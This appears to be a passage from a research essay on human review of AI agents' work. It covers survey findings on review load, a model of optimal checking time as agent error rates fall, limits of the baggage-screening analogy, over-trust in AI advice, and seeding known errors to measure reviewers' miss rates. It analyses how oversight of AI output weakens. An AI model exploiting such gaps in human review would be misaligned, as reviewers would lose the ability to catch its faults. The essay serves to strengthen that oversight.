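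Developers elsewhere also report more review work. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents said more pull requests had needed review since AI-authored ones became common. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on a survey and on interviews with 24 developers who had high review loads. It warns that growing volume can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Developers who used AI to help review did not report less difficulty keeping up.

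*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests produced jointly by people and AI in the open-source projects it examined closed without an explicit review. However, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which AI-generated code went through more rounds of review than code written by people, so reviewers do not always approve it readily.

### When an agent makes fewer errors

As with weapons in luggage, when an agent makes errors less often, reviewers may miss fewer in total, even if they miss a larger share. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and the reviewer's miss rate doubles from 20% to 40% because errors are rarer. The table gives the results for 1,000 items, and its middle row shows the result if the miss rate stays at 20%.

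| Agent's error rate | Reviewer's miss rate | Errors caught | Errors that slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 80 | 20 |
| 1% | 20% | 8 | 2 |
| 1% | 40% | 6 | 4 |

The share of items with a missed error falls from 2% to 0.4%, a fivefold improvement, although the agent improved tenfold.

But agents that work faster or more reliably may also produce more for people to review. If the number of items grows fivefold, to 5,000, the reviewer again lets 20 errors through. In a similar example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), applications to a review agency triple while better screening halves its error rate, so the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

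Each error also takes more work to catch when errors are rare. If a review takes ten minutes, the reviewer in the table spends about two hours per error caught when the agent's error rate is 10%, and about 28 hours when it is 1%. If the error rate is low enough, the reviewer's time spent checking every item costs more than the errors would.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how long a reviewer should spend on each draft. In his model, a reviewer who has not yet found an error is equally likely to find it in each further minute. If q is the error rate, the best checking time is

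checking time = κ × ln(q / q†)

κ (kappa) is the average time needed to find an error when one is present, and q† is the error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. q† equals κ / (C − R), where C is the time lost if an error goes undetected and R is the time needed to repair an error the reviewer finds.

Lijo's example uses five minutes for κ, 600 for C and ten for R, so q† is about 0.85%. When the agent's error rate is 10%, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on a draft and will miss 8.5% of the errors. When it is 1%, the reviewer should spend only about 50 seconds and will miss 85%. About 0.85% of the drafts end up with an undetected error in both cases, so the better agent saves review time but does not make the final work more reliable.

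This resembles Drury and Addison's idea that factory inspectors let through a constant percentage of faulty items, but the reviewer in Lijo's model has no quality target, and the constant percentage comes from weighing the time spent checking against the harm of an error. A rising miss rate may therefore be a sensible response to a better agent, if the reviewer knows the error rate and how much harm an error would do. Reviewers who believe the agent is ten times more reliable than it is will check too little, and in Lijo's model they let through up to ten times as many errors as they should.

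There is little evidence that people follow this rule. Lijo tested some of its predictions on an AI reviewer, which checked either nearly everything or nearly nothing instead of adjusting gradually. His model also leaves out false alarms and assumes that each draft has at most one important error.

### What may not carry over

A screener knows roughly what a gun looks like, but an agent's error may have no known appearance. A command that deletes files may be correct in one folder and disastrous in another. An error can also be an omission, such as a test the agent never wrote. Guidance may therefore matter less in agent review. If so, the weaker guidance that results from rarity may do less harm, and remedies that strengthen guidance may help less. Guidance should matter more for errors with a recognisable form, such as a password left in the code.

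Reviewers also read instead of scanning. A developer may read every line of a change and still not notice that it fails when a list is empty, because finding the error requires working out what the code does. Such misses resemble identification errors more than search errors. A reviewer who stops early could then have read the whole page but given up on understanding a function. Eye tracking could show whether reviewers had read a faulty line, but not whether they had thought it through.

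Feedback on missed errors often comes late or not at all. A fault may surface months after the reviewer approved the program, and someone else may fix it. In laboratory tasks, withholding feedback often weakened the criterion shift and sometimes reversed it, so rarity may affect reviewers less than it affects volunteers who learn the answer after every trial. But a reviewer who objects to sound code may hear about it from its author within minutes. Reviewers who learn of their false alarms but not their misses have a reason to require more evidence before reporting an error, whatever the true error rate.

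Trust in the agent may matter as much as the rarity of errors. Baggage screeners get no advice from the bags they search, but an agent presents its work as finished and often explains why it is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants adopted an AI's suggested answer 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions in this analysis, so people can follow bad advice even when errors are common. Volunteers who relied on computer marks in mammograms made a similar mistake.

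The effects of trust and of rare errors on reviewers are hard to separate, since people have good reason to trust an agent that seldom errs. Researchers could show reviewers the same code at the same error rate, and say that an agent wrote it in one condition and a colleague wrote it in the other. Any difference in missed errors would then come from what reviewers believe about the author.

Reviewers may also lose the ability to recognise errors if they rarely practise. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites an observational study of colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before AI-assisted detection was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. Differences between the patients or in the doctors' effort could explain some of the fall. But if skill does decline, adjusting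 reviewers' criterion to suit the error rate will not be enough to restore detection.

### Seeding errors in review queues

Software testers have planted errors for decades. In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed adding known errors to a program before testing it. As with injected defects in a factory, testers can use the share of planted errors they find to estimate how many real ones remain. In 1978, Richard DeMillo and others described mutation testing, in which software makes many slightly altered copies of a program and checks whether the program's automated tests detect each change.

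Mutation testing measures how well software tests catch errors deliberately added to the code. Gan and Gan extend the idea to human reviewers, whose ability to detect errors is hard to measure when real errors are rare. Seeded errors are the software equivalent of injected targets, so they might also make reviewers better at finding real errors.

The most relevant experiment on that second use tested people who label images for training AI. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) recruited 290 users of an image-labelling app to identify blast cells. A third of the images had known answers, and users received feedback only on those. Blast cells made up 20% of the other images throughout. When the researchers raised the share of blast cells among the known images from 20% to 50%, users missed fewer blast cells in the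 other images but gave more false alarms.

The change raised overall prevalence only from 20% to 30%, so the feedback may have had more influence than the extra blast cells. The result supports seeding in work where people judge one item after another and receive feedback on some of them. It is weaker evidence for code review, because every blast cell belongs to one familiar category and judging one takes little reading.

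Epping and colleagues also used the known images to correct people's answers. Some users gave the probability that a cell was a blast cell instead of answering "yes" or "no". When known images had the same 20% prevalence as the rest, a vote among nine "yes" or "no" answers missed 28% of blast cells. Averaging nine probabilities, and correcting both the individual answers and the averages for bias, reduced this to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. But correcting only the individual answers raised each person's miss rate from between 35% and 40% to about 60%. The method therefore suits work where each item gets many judgements, and few pull requests get that many.

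A majority vote without such a correction can increase the miss rate. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, individuals missed 51.1% of blast cells at 10% prevalence, and groups of seven missed more. When most people miss a target, most members of a group usually miss it too.

Seeded errors should resemble the agent's real ones, since laboratory probe trials did not help people find a target that never appeared in them. This is difficult when nobody knows what the undiscovered errors look like. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and notes that nobody knows how closely the mix resembles the errors in real papers. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. The physicians in the study by Biro and others caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people may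 not share this weakness, but a queue seeded only with wrong numbers or faulty lines would not show whether they do. Past errors that escaped review and caused trouble later are a better source of seeds than invented ones, although they represent only the errors that people eventually found.

Seeding also takes reviewers' time. By the injection formula, raising prevalence from 1% to 10% requires 100 seeded items for every 1,000 real ones. At ten minutes each, the seeded items would take about 17 hours to review. If seeding brought the miss rate in the earlier example back from 40% to 20%, the reviewer would catch two more real errors, each requiring over eight hours of extra review. This is worthwhile only if a missed error would do more harm than losing that time, and extra false alarms would take up even more of it. Seeded permission requests would take much less time, about eight minutes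 for 100 requests at five seconds each.

A team that only wants to measure its miss rate needs fewer seeds. Fifty would take about eight hours to review and give an estimate accurate to within 10 to 15 percentage points. The team could seed a few items a week, but would then wait months for the result.

Seeded errors are harder to remove safely from a pull request than from baggage screening, where an artificial gun exists only in the X-ray image. A seeded error in a pull request is working code, so if the reviewer misses it and approves the request, it could become part of the program. No published study seems to have tested how to prevent this in agent review. In its experiment, Anthropic avoided the danger by changing only the text that testers saw, so the dangerous command never ran even if they approved it.

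For code, a team could put each seeded error in a separate copy that nobody can merge, as mutation testing does, and reveal it as soon as the reviewer decides. The reviewer would then have to check the original version too, just as screeners look at a bag again after finding an artificial threat. Until it reveals the error, the team would also have to stop other people and agents from building on the altered copy. Seeding can still work if reviewers know about it in advance, since Chen and Howe's volunteers knew about the injected targets and still became more willing to report a target. But reviewers would need to report every suspected error in the same way, or they may dismiss a real one as another test.
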